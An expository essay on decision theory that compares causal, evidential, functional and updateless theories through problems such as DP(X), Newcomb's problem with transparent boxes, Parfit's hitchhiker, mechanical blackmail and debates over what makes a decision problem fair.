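The argument assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one choice. This excludes theories that strictly require ratifiability, because some problems have no ratifiable choice, but not refinements that let an agent fall back on an unratifiable one. Adding an exception to X does not help, because "Follow X, but in DP(X) take the better box" is a new theory, X+, and the same recipe yields DP(X+). If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities, the organiser can set the contents of the box according to what the theory permits for an agent with those priors.

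Y need not be a good theory. It only has to beat X in one problem, and its own followers lose to someone in DP(Y). So the argument gives no reason to abandon X for Y. It is against the claim that there is a theory whose followers do at least as well as everyone else in every fair problem.

To set up DP(X), the organiser only has to compute what X recommends, which must be possible if agents are to use X at all. He need not know who will turn up or which theory she follows. DP(X) therefore avoids a possible objection to Newcomb's problem, that it requires someone who can foresee what a particular agent will do. Once the organiser has filled the boxes, followers of X and Y find the same sums in them, and each act has the same consequences whoever chooses it, so a causal theorist cannot say that the richer agent had better options.

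An FDT agent facing DP(FDT) takes the clear box and gets $1,000. She reasons that if her decision function returned "opaque", FDT would permit taking the opaque box, so the organiser would have left it empty and she would get nothing. If it returned "clear", she would get $1,000. Having chosen the clear box, she can infer that the opaque box holds $2,000, but she leaves it behind. An EDT agent who knows that she follows EDT also takes the clear box in DP(EDT), because taking the opaque box would be conclusive evidence that it is empty. But a CDT agent who faces DP(FDT) and can work out what FDT recommends knows that the opaque box is full, so she takes it and gets $2,000.

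DP(CDT) is stranger. Let q be a CDT agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking it is then worth $2,000 × q to her, so CDT permits it whenever q is at least one half. But in that case the box is empty, and if q is less than one half, the box is full. An agent who thinks the box 90% likely to be full is looking at an empty one, and an agent who thinks it 10% likely is looking at a full one. No probability she could settle on would match the contents. (Agents who reason about their own output run into further trouble of this kind, with or without an organiser.)

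### Copies and simulations

Yudkowsky and Soares had already noticed a simpler game with the same structure. Their examples use Fiona, who follows FDT, Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, because her copy does whatever she does, but Carl and Eve might win. The game has no stated sums of money, but it is harsher than DP(FDT), where Fiona still gets $1,000.

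They respond that the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that to judge her performance we should look at how Carl does when he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They admit that they do not know a principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists.

The recipe for DP(X) does supply matching problems, because any theory can take the place of X. It also limits what a theory's followers can earn in that theory's own problem. The opaque box holds $2,000 only if the theory forbids taking it, so its followers can get at most $1,000, which is what Fiona gets. On the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, then, FDT does as well as any theory could. But that comparison is between Fiona's result in one problem and Carl's result in another. In DP(FDT) itself, Carl still gets twice as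 much as Fiona.

A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, made a similar complaint about timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. TDT, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats the decision-maker as a computational process and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The post begins with a case that its author considers clearly unfair. Omega, the forum's usual name for a predictor who is always right, puts $1,000 in box A. If Omega detects that the agent runs TDT, it leaves box B empty. Otherwise, it puts $1,000,000 in box B.

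In the first of the two problems that the author considers fair, Omega has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the simulated agent took only that box. Omega never examines the agent who is now choosing. An agent who runs TDT reasons that her choice and the simulation's must match, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can follow her reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If box A held nearly $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, the other agents would get almost twice as much as she does.

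The second problem has ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated TDT agents many times and put $1,000,000 in the box they are least likely to choose. If several boxes tie, it picks the one with the lowest number. TDT agents do best by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and a TDT agent has a 10% chance of finding it. Agents that don't use TDT can work this out and take box 1.

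| Problem | TDT agent gets | CDT or EDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Omega detects TDT | $1,000 at most | $1,001,000 |
| Simulation of a TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ten boxes | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 |

Choosing at random is the usual response to an opponent who has guessed one's move. It would work here if Omega also broke ties at random, since every agent would then have the same 10% chance of getting the money. But the tie-breaking rule is published, so other agents can work out which box holds the money. The TDT agent cannot use this information without changing where Omega put the money. With a hundred boxes, her chance would fall to 1%, while the other agents would still be certain to get it.

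Some readers of the post replied that these problems are really versions of the first, unfair case. One of them imagined an agent identical to a TDT agent except for some irrelevant detail, such as a comment in its source code. If this agent can tell that Omega simulated a program without the comment, it knows that its own choice is not the simulated one, so it can take both boxes and win. On this view, Omega penalises an agent for being the program it simulated, however well that program makes choices.

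Agents could try to exploit such details, but two agents that treat a stray comment as enough to separate their choices may also stop cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where TDT's supporters want them to recognise each other as twins. Omega can also always simulate the version with the comment, which then does worse than its relatives in the corresponding problem. The post concludes that each precise version of TDT would have a problem of its own, and the recipe for DP(X) later produced such problems for theories in general.

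Another reader described a variant in which Omega treats every agent the same way. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. As before, it fills box B if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. If CDT recommends taking two boxes and TDT recommends taking one, box B is full half the time for every agent.

| Recommendations | TDT agent averages | CDT agent averages |
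|---|---|---|
| TDT one box, CDT two | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Both one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

(The reader gave the CDT agent's average as $500,500, but she collects the $1,000 in box A every time.) TDT's followers end up $1,000 poorer than CDT's, even though Omega is as likely to simulate one theory as the other. They would do far worse if TDT recommended two boxes. A defender of TDT pointed out that CDT's advice causes everyone's losses, since all the agents would get $1,000,000 if CDT recommended one box. On this view, CDT's followers just lose slightly less from the mistake. A causal theorist would answer that no individual CDT agent can put the missing money into the box by taking only one. Still, the case shows that even when a problem treats theories symmetrically, the theory whose followers earn the most may not give the advice they should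 most want from it.

### What may a payoff depend on?

Anyone who calls such problems unfair needs a principle that excludes them but keeps Newcomb's problem, since much of the reputation of one-boxing theories comes from that problem. Most proposed principles specify what a payoff may depend on.

On the narrowest definition of a fair problem, payoffs may depend only on the agent's physical act. CDT suits such problems, but this definition excludes Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the opaque box depend on the prediction. A wider definition includes Newcomb's problem by also allowing payoffs to depend on the decision the agent's procedure reaches in her actual situation, and therefore on a forecast of that decision. According to readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Yudkowsky used such a definition in his paper on TDT, where a fair test depends on what an agent does and what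 others predict she will do, but not on what she is.

The widest definition of a fair problem lets payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy, including what she would have done in situations that never arise. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes counts as fair only under a definition this wide, since the larger box may be empty because of what the player would have done if it had been full. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, adopted such a definition, on which payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies and not directly on their algorithm. For example, an offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. It becomes unfair if the $10 goes only to agents who chose X because it comes first in the alphabet.

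Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, ranked the theories by their performance on classes of problems. In his terms, one procedure dominates another if it performs well on every problem where the other does, and also on some where the other does badly. Performing well means having a higher expected utility before entering the problem. Hintze argued that the timeless procedure dominates the causal and evidential ones, and that the updateless procedure dominates the timeless one. A dominant procedure does not have to be unbeaten on every problem, but it must perform well wherever the weaker one does, so problems like DP(X) can affect the ranking. A causal agent who faces DP(TDT) takes $2,000 and a timeless agent takes $1,000, so the first of Hintze's conclusions holds only for a class that leaves DP(TDT) out.

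None of the three definitions excludes this problem. Once theory X is specified, the boxes hold fixed sums. Everyone who takes the clear box gets $1,000, and everyone who takes the opaque box gets the same amount as anyone else who takes it. The payoff therefore depends only on the act, so the problem meets even the narrowest definition, which Newcomb's problem does not, and it meets the wider ones too. The alphabet example gives no reason to exclude it either, because the organiser ignores why an agent chose a box.

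Yudkowsky and Soares's informal standard also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate. This may exclude DP(CDT), where no probability a CDT agent could assign to a box being full fits the facts. It does not exclude DP(FDT), because Fiona correctly believes that she will take the clear box and that $2,000 will remain in the other. So DP(FDT) meets their standard as written, and FDT loses in it. When they report that they could not find an "intuitively fair" problem in which FDT loses, they are relying on an intuition about the copy of Fiona that their definition does not include.

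A stricter definition could require that changing one's choice have the same effect on winnings for every agent. Suppose that X recommends the clear box. A follower of Y who switches from the clear box to the opaque one gains $1,000. But if X had recommended the opaque box, the organiser would have left it empty, and a follower of X who switched on X's advice would have lost $1,000. DP(X) therefore treats the two agents differently. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor treats all agents alike, because anyone who switched from one box to two would go from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

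This definition separates fair problems from unfair ones as defenders of FDT want, but only on their own view of what would happen if an agent chose differently. A causal theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed. On her view, a follower of X who reached for the opaque box would find the $2,000 already there, as a follower of Y does, so DP(X) treats them alike. Newcomb's problem treats everyone alike for the same reason, so she has no reason to exclude one problem and keep the other. Bales found the same difficulty with the words "make a difference" in his condition on comparing agents. The stricter definition states what FDT's supporters mean by fairness, but they cannot use it to persuade someone who rejects their account of dependence.

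### Do the two agents face the same problem?

Skalse considers another defense of X, which is to deny that its followers and their rivals face the same problem. They have the same boxes in front of them and the same information, but an agent who knows that she follows X is sure that if she takes the opaque box, it is empty. For a follower of Y, taking the box is no evidence about what X permits. The two agents therefore assign different probabilities to the box's contents given each act.

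He distinguishes three senses in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and acts, the acts have the same consequences, and corresponding outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents make identical observations before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

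Physically equivalent situations are usually experientially equivalent, and experientially equivalent situations are usually epistemically equivalent. DP(X) is an exception to the second rule. Followers of X and Y face physically and experientially equivalent situations, but they are in different epistemic states because they know which theory they follow. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, then followers of X and Y face different problems, and X has not done worse than Y in the same problem.

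This defence makes it harder to use Newcomb's problem to compare decision theories. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know which theory they follow can foresee their own choices, so they disagree about whether the million is there, as Weatherson pointed out in reply to Ahmed. Their situations are therefore not epistemically equivalent, and $990,000 and $11,000 are no longer results from the same problem. A supporter of FDT who uses the defence to excuse Fiona's loss in DP(FDT) gives up the best-known evidence that FDT does better than CDT. The comparison would be legitimate only between agents who cannot predict their own choices, and Skalse notes that one may find this undesirable.

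A weaker condition would avoid that drawback. We could say that agents face the same problem when they agree on how probable each state is given each act, even if they expect to perform different acts. One-boxers and two-boxers can meet this condition in Newcomb's problem. In DP(X), when X forbids the opaque box, a follower of X gives probability 0 to the box being full if she takes it, while her rival gives it probability 1. The condition therefore keeps Newcomb's problem and excludes DP(X). But EDT uses these same conditional probabilities to evaluate acts. A causal theorist thinks they can mislead an agent about what her act would achieve, so she need not accept them as the test of whether two people face the same choice.

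### Choosing rightly and earning less

One can also accept that the agents face the same problem but deny that the poorer one made a mistake. Skalse points out that the usual comparison with a lucky lottery winner does not quite fit, because the ticket buyer lacks information, while the agent in DP(X) has information that logically entails what is in the opaque box.

A better argument for the same conclusion compares what X's followers get under each recommendation. They get $1,000 if X recommends the clear box and nothing if it recommends the opaque box. So "clear" seems to be the right recommendation for X, even though followers of Y earn more by doing the opposite. This argument suits FDT particularly well, since Fiona chooses by asking which output of her decision function would be best. With this argument, she claims only that she could not have done better if her theory had recommended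 something else, not that nobody does better than she does.

The reply is awkward for a different reason, because it seems to make what is rational in a problem depend on which theory one already follows. X's follower is right to take the clear box, yet Y's follower presumably does nothing wrong by taking the $2,000, even if both face the same problem. Skalse does not see how to make this idea precise, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems after all. A causal theorist may also ask what "right for X" means when the $2,000 is already in the box and the follower could take it. The answer has to involve a world in which X recommends something else and the box is therefore empty, but she considers that world irrelevant to deciding what to do in this one.

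### The 2026 exchange about unfair problems

In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog criticised FDT on LessWrong, partly by attacking the claim that its followers get the most utility. He pointed out that FDT's followers would do badly if a government tortured everyone who believed in FDT. He thought that if FDT's supporters call this case unfair, they should say the same of Newcomb's problem, where the money in the box also depends on how the agent decides. Supporters of each theory can claim that it secures the most utility of the kind they consider relevant, so the claim cannot settle which kind matters.

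*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that appeals to fairness are legitimate and that critics of FDT demand more of it than of any other rule for making decisions. The post sets out four rules for a fair problem: the agent gets to make decisions; predictors can simulate her perfectly; she knows everything about the setup in advance, including which simulations she might be in; and predictors can simulate her actions but have no access to information about her decision theory.

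The post applies these rules to "Newcomb's Revenge", a version of the mind reader's test described earlier. A predictor called Omicron simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. He pays the real agent $1,000,000 if the simulated agent takes both boxes, and lets her take an extra $1,000 either way. If the simulated FDT agent believes she is facing the ordinary problem, she takes one box, and the real agent ends up with $1,000. But if the simulated agent knows she is playing Omicron's game, as the third rule requires, she takes both boxes, and the real agent collects $1,001,000. So FDT does badly in this game only if Omicron deceives the simulated agent.

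The post adds that if a predictor may deceive, one can make any theory win. In "Newcomb's Apology", the predictor pays for one-boxing in the simulated problem. FDT then earns $1,001,000 and CDT $1,000, the reverse of the figures in Newcomb's Revenge. Likewise, for every predictor who gives $1,000,000 only to followers of CDT, there could be one who gives it only to followers of FDT. The post proposes scoring each theory by its average over all problems, with equal weight on both problems in such a pair. The pairs then cancel, so the ranking depends only on the fair problems.

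The arithmetic is correct for these three problems. Let w be the weight of Newcomb's problem, where FDT is $999,000 ahead of CDT. FDT gets $1,000,000 less than CDT in Newcomb's Revenge and $1,000,000 more in Newcomb's Apology, so if these two have equal weight, FDT's overall lead is $999,000 × w. If the Revenge's weight exceeds the Apology's by more than 0.999 × w, CDT comes out ahead. The argument therefore depends on the equal weights, and the symmetry of their descriptions is only a weak reason to think that agents will meet the two problems equally often.

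The four rules do not exclude DP(X). The agent knows the whole setup, nobody deceives her, and the organiser has no information about her decision theory. He has information about X, which may or may not be the theory she follows. Excluding the problem would require forbidding payoffs that depend on what another agent would do, which would also exclude much of ordinary strategic interaction.

The argument from symmetry is stronger here. The natural partner of DP(FDT) is DP(CDT). Suppose that each theory gives a definite recommendation in its own problem and that followers of the other theory can work out that recommendation. Carl then finishes $1,000 ahead of Fiona in DP(FDT), and she finishes $1,000 ahead of him in DP(CDT). If the two problems have equal weight, these differences cancel and don't affect which theory has the better average. But Skalse attacked the claim that some theory never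 loses, and a theory with a better average can still lose in some problems.

Readers of the 2026 reply objected that its rules already favour one side. One argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair under other reasonable definitions of fairness, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the causally most useful act. Another suggested that an evidential theorist could call a problem fair when its outcomes depend evidentially on the agent's decision, a causal theorist when they depend causally, and a functional theorist when they depend logically. He added that Newcomb's problem need not be unfair on any of these definitions, since the theories would still judge its outcomes differently.

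The reply defended the rule against deception with an example that makes it harder to avoid choosing weights. The example combines a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the clear box and $1,000 at stake in the other, and a version of Omicron's game that awards $1 billion to agents who would take both boxes in the small problem. An FDT agent who finds herself in the small problem may be a simulation that Omicron is running. If she gives the two games equal weight, she takes both boxes, because a chance of $1 billion matters far more than $1,000. She takes one box only if she considers Omicron's game about a million times less important or less likely. Her choice in the small problem therefore depends on which other problems are being considered, and the reply concluded that one must fix a set of problems and their weights before asking what a theory recommends in any one of them.

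## Should we judge the act, the policy or the procedure?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses before she finds out what the predictor did. In a variant where she finds out first, the ranking of decision theories depends on when we score them. Someone who sees a full box does better by taking both boxes, but people who would do that rarely find the box full.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

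Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which the agent can see into both boxes. The sums are the same and the predictor is still 99% accurate, but she now puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only box B.

Suppose the agent sees the million. She can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or box B alone for $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both, as it did when box B was opaque. EDT now recommends this too, because once she sees the money, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

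Before she looks, the agent has four possible policies. She can plan to take one box or both if box B is full, and one box or both if it is empty.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

Anyone who finds box B empty does better by taking both boxes, so only the first and third rows need comparing. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind sees a full box 99 times in 100, and an agent who would take it sees one once in 100. Before anyone looks, the policy of leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected payoff, by $979,010, and it keeps an advantage as long as the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%. Once an agent has seen the million, they get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

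FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even then. Fiona, the FDT agent, sees that both boxes are full and asks what her decision function should return for that input. If it returned "both", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she values that output at $11,000 and the output "box B only" at $990,010. UDT gives the same answer because it chooses the policy that is best according to the prior.

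Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same choice in a different setting. He is dying in the desert, and a driver offers him a lift if he promises to pay her $1,000 in the city. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, hitchhikers who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would not pay lose $990,000, which is again a difference of $979,010. CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money on arrival, and FDT recommends paying.

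Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but the player with two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how they are worded. The box story draws attention to the money left behind, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to a death in the desert. Cheating someone who saved your life also seems immoral. But if the utilities already include any debt the hitchhiker feels, gratitude is not a reason to treat the two cases differently.

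### Mechanical blackmail

Following a policy costs the player with the full boxes only $1,000. It can cost far more in a case that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly, and she starts the program, which sends the agent a letter, if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay after receiving the letter.

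A CDT or EDT agent who has received the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends the letter. Fiona would refuse, so she never gets one. Before any of this happens, the CDT and EDT agents would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

The result changes if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects someone who would refuse to pay up, and suppose that she always recognises people who would pay. Then:

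Average loss from the policy of paying: $1,000

Average loss from the policy of refusing: $1,000,000 × e

Refusing is the better policy as long as e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusers lose $900 on average and Fiona refuses. They also say she would pay if the rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. She would pay at 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100 on average.

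At an error rate of 0.09%, nine refusers in every 10,000 receive the letter. Each of them could save $999,000 by paying, and each knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Fiona still refuses, because her policy of refusing saves $100 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses.

The best policy also depends on who sends such letters. Suppose one blackmailer in 500 starts the program without predicting anything, and the others always predict correctly. A refuser then loses $2,000 on average, so paying is the better policy. To know whether to refuse, the agent needs to estimate what fraction of blackmailers make no prediction.

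### MacAskill's objection to "most utility"

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT mainly by arguing that it gets agents the most utility. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this claim has no fixed meaning. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) collects passages in which they sometimes compare what agents who follow each theory receive, sometimes what an agent would average by facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes what an agent can expect, without specifying when she forms the expectation. They also let Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, act to benefit worlds in which she observed something else.

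He recommends first stating what one is evaluating. A theory can evaluate acts, characters, rules or procedures, some of them only indirectly. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for instance, evaluates sets of rules by their consequences but acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences.

MacAskill also distinguishes a *criterion of rightness* from a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness is the standard a choice must meet to be right, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player would do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises and being kind to friends than by trying to calculate the consequences of every act.

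MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as usually asking which theory would produce the most utility over an agent's life if she followed it. That is a question about procedures, whereas philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for acts. If MacAskill is right, a causal theorist can accept every figure in the table above and still say that someone who sees the million should take both boxes.

MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill imagines that a long-dead predictor has filled some boxes for his daughter. If he did not know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she did not, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would then take everything there. One reader replied that he would want his child to follow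 FDT in both cases. They disagree because MacAskill switches from judging the policy to judging the act once he knows the contents, and the reader does not.

MacAskill also points out that nobody could run any of these theories all the time, because the calculations are too long and simple heuristics would do better. This is a good objection to the claim that FDT is the best procedure for a person to run. It is weaker against a claim about what an agent should do in one situation, such as when it sees two full boxes. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Abram Demski suggested evaluating the output of an agent's algorithm for a given input, which avoids the question of how much thinking the agent can do.

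MacAskill proposes *global causal decision theory*, which applies the causal standard to everything one might evaluate, so that the right act, the right character and the right rule are each the one with the highest expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be a person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is. Likewise, the hitchhiker has reason to become someone who pays, although paying is the wrong act once he is in the city. MacAskill holds that cooperating or paying in these cases is an irrational act that results from a disposition it was rational to have, so no one thing is both rational and irrational.

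If the disposition is effective, the hitchhiker cannot both have it and keep his money. Global CDT recommends both, so he cannot satisfy both verdicts. The verdicts are consistent because they concern different things, but they may disappoint someone who wanted a decision theory to settle what to do at the cash machine. Demski rejects the separation for a related reason. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts.

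### UDT's standard

Demski also answered the charge of vagueness. He said FDT was partly vague by design, since it was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories. UDT has a definite standard. It gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest ex ante expected utility, which is computed from the agent's own prior before the agent has observed anything in the problem.

MacAskill had seen this reply in comments on a draft, and he objected with a sandwich example. Suppose my prior was that I prefer avocado to hummus, but I have since tasted both and found I prefer hummus. He argued that avocado has the highest expected utility by my prior, even though I should obviously choose hummus.

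Demski replied that this compares the wrong things, because my policy can be to eat whichever sandwich I turn out to prefer. Suppose the prior probability that I prefer avocado is 60%, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Under the prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, while choosing the sandwich I prefer has an expected value of 1. UDT therefore recommends hummus if I discover that I prefer it.

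This answer succeeds, and it also helps to identify the problems in which UDT disagrees with ordinary updating. By the prior, a policy f has the value

V(f) = Σ P(x given f) × E[U given x and f], summed over the possible observations x

In the sandwich case, my plan for one discovery doesn't affect how likely the other discovery is or what I would enjoy after making that other discovery. Each term of the sum then depends only on what the policy prescribes for that observation, so I can maximise the terms one at a time, which is what updating does. But in the transparent Newcomb problem, my plan for a full box affects the probability of seeing one. If I maximise the term for a full box on its own, I take both boxes, but a policy of taking both makes me very unlikely to see a full box.

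Demski concludes that the statement of a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. For example, an agent might find $1,001,000 on a table, with no predictor involved, and have the option to leave $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT treat this the same as choosing whether to take one or both of two full boxes. UDT treats them as different problems because the probability of finding the money depends on the agent's policy only when a predictor fills the boxes.

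His standard gives a precise meaning to the claim that UDT does best, but it is not a neutral test, because ex ante expected utility is what UDT maximises. Demski says there is still an asymmetry, because CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would in many cases pick FDT over their own theory, whereas FDT agents would keep theirs.

### Where the theories intervene

FDT differs from CDT in two ways that are easy to confuse. It uses a wider notion of dependence, and it does not condition on what the agent has observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two differences.

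An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. A *mechanised* graph gives each of these nodes a second node, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, here written R, which amounts to her policy. In the transparent version, R influences the prediction, the prediction determines what the agent sees, and what she sees and R together determine D. As before, an EDT agent conditions on the act D and a CDT agent intervenes on it, and both take the observations as given. An FDT agent intervenes on R instead and leaves the observations out, so she maximises

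E[U | do(R = r)]

When an EDT agent supposes that she performs an act, she learns something about her own rule, and through it about the prediction. This favours one-boxing when the box is opaque. When the box is transparent, she already knows the prediction, so the act gives her no further evidence about it. A CDT agent sets her act, D, directly and cuts it off from her rule, R, so she never treats the act as evidence about the prediction. An FDT agent sets R and ignores what she has seen, so both the prediction and the act can change in her calculation.

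MacDermott and colleagues point out that evaluating rules instead of acts does not by itself change the choice. An agent who compares rules but still takes the million as given will prefer the rule that takes both boxes. To act as she would have bound herself to act, she has to both compare rules and stop conditioning on her observations. They call theories that do both *updateless* and the others *updateful*. Combining this distinction with the evidential, causal and functional notions of dependence gives six theories.

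| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, all three updateless theories recommend leaving the $1,000, and all three updateful theories recommend taking it. Ordinary causation from the rule to the prediction is enough to support FDT's advice there, without its disputed notion of subjunctive dependence. That wider notion makes a difference in the twin case, where changing one twin's rule has no physical effect on the other's. An updateless CDT agent therefore defects, while an FDT agent cooperates because it treats both rules as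 results of the same source code.

The rule influenced the predictor before the agent arrived, so setting R to a different value means imagining that the agent had a different rule all along. Someone who asks what the agent can bring about now may think her rule is no longer up to her, and so may deny that this lets a causal theorist one-box without giving up causation. The graph shows where CDT and its updateless version differ, but it does not establish which node a rational agent should evaluate.

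The graphs also show why the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a full box and not simply the agent's act. Suppose the predictor filled box B whenever she expected the agent to take one box, and the agent's rule was to take one box if and only if box B was empty. The agent would then take both boxes if the predictor filled box B and one if she left it empty, so any forecast of the act would be wrong. Forecasting the rule, or the part of it that concerns a full box, avoids this circularity because the rule does not depend on what the agent sees.

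### Why should the prior bind an agent who has learned more?

Demski compares Fiona, when she is unlucky, with a gambler who took a bet at very good odds and lost. The loss does not show that the bet was a mistake. But the gambler has nothing left to decide, while the refuser who holds the blackmail letter can still save $999,000.

Another of MacAskill's readers, who worked at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, gave an example in which the loser does have a choice. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. If she loses, she can pay or back out. If she wins, the predictor pays her only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. If he predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth 50 cents on average and the policy of backing out is worth nothing. But someone who has just lost gains nothing by paying, so agents who always do what is best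 given what they know cannot profit from this bet, however favourable the odds.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if CDT and EDT agents knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full, though a rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. Wells's Eva, who paid $2,000 not to see a light, had the same problem. Finally, they think the correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends switching to another theory for future dilemmas.

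A causal theorist can hold that it is rational to bind oneself in advance but not to act as though bound when one isn't. Binding oneself before the prediction causes box B to be full, whereas leaving the $1,000 after seeing the million causes only the loss of $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind her later self and then have good reason to wish she were free. Other philosophers have defended following through on plans. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute in this way. Some defenders first evaluate deliberative procedures, then defend acting on a beneficial one even against one's present preferences.

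Even Dai, who proposed UDT, found one form of the objection hard to answer. He was discussing MacAskill's Bomb case, in which FDT recommends taking a box with a visible bomb inside. Another reader remarked that a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to that choice before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she had made no binding commitment and that, given her selfish values, avoiding the bomb was now rational. He did not know how to answer this unless someone could show that such values are wrong.

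Another objection is that the prior may be badly mistaken. Suppose the agent's prior gives her an even chance of winning the coin bet, but the coin is biased and she wins only 10% of the time. If she always pays when she loses, she loses 70 cents a bet on average. An agent who backs out on losing neither gains nor loses anything, whatever her prior was. An agent can therefore follow a policy that is optimal ex ante by her own prior and still do worse than an agent who updates.

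*In defense of open minded UDT* replies to this kind of worry that bad priors cause trouble for every Bayesian theory. Someone who starts out confident that God will reward her after death for never eating apples will go without apples all her life, even if she updates in the ordinary way. The paper also replies that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. But no evidence in this life would correct the belief about apples, whereas losing the bet is evidence, and it protects an agent who acts on it. Bad priors can harm updateless agents more than updating ones in problems like the bet, where what an agent does in one situation affects its payoff in another that it has already ruled out. They need not do more harm where the situations are independent, since a policy can then respond to evidence just as updating would.

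Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs to maximise expected value by a given prior, but thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments. They may keep acting on early beliefs that later experience should have corrected, and agents with different priors may follow conflicting policies. This is a judgement about which environments are common, so it does not refute the claim that UDT is ex ante optimal. But it gives an agent who doubts her prior a reason to care about more than ex ante optimality.

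### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied proposes a way to keep the practical advice of updateless theories without claiming that each act they recommend is rational. He suggests that their supporters have been studying *commitment theory*, which concerns how we should force our future selves to be irrational, rather than decision theory, which concerns which choices are rational.

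Schmied begins with a blackmail case in which everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing. We cannot prepare separately for every such situation, so he recommends committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which he calls "the great commitment". A hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays the driver on reaching the city. He may think paying is irrational, but he feels bound to cooperate with his past self. Schmied says such a person acts as FDT recommends without having to believe that he can change the past or affect alternative realities.

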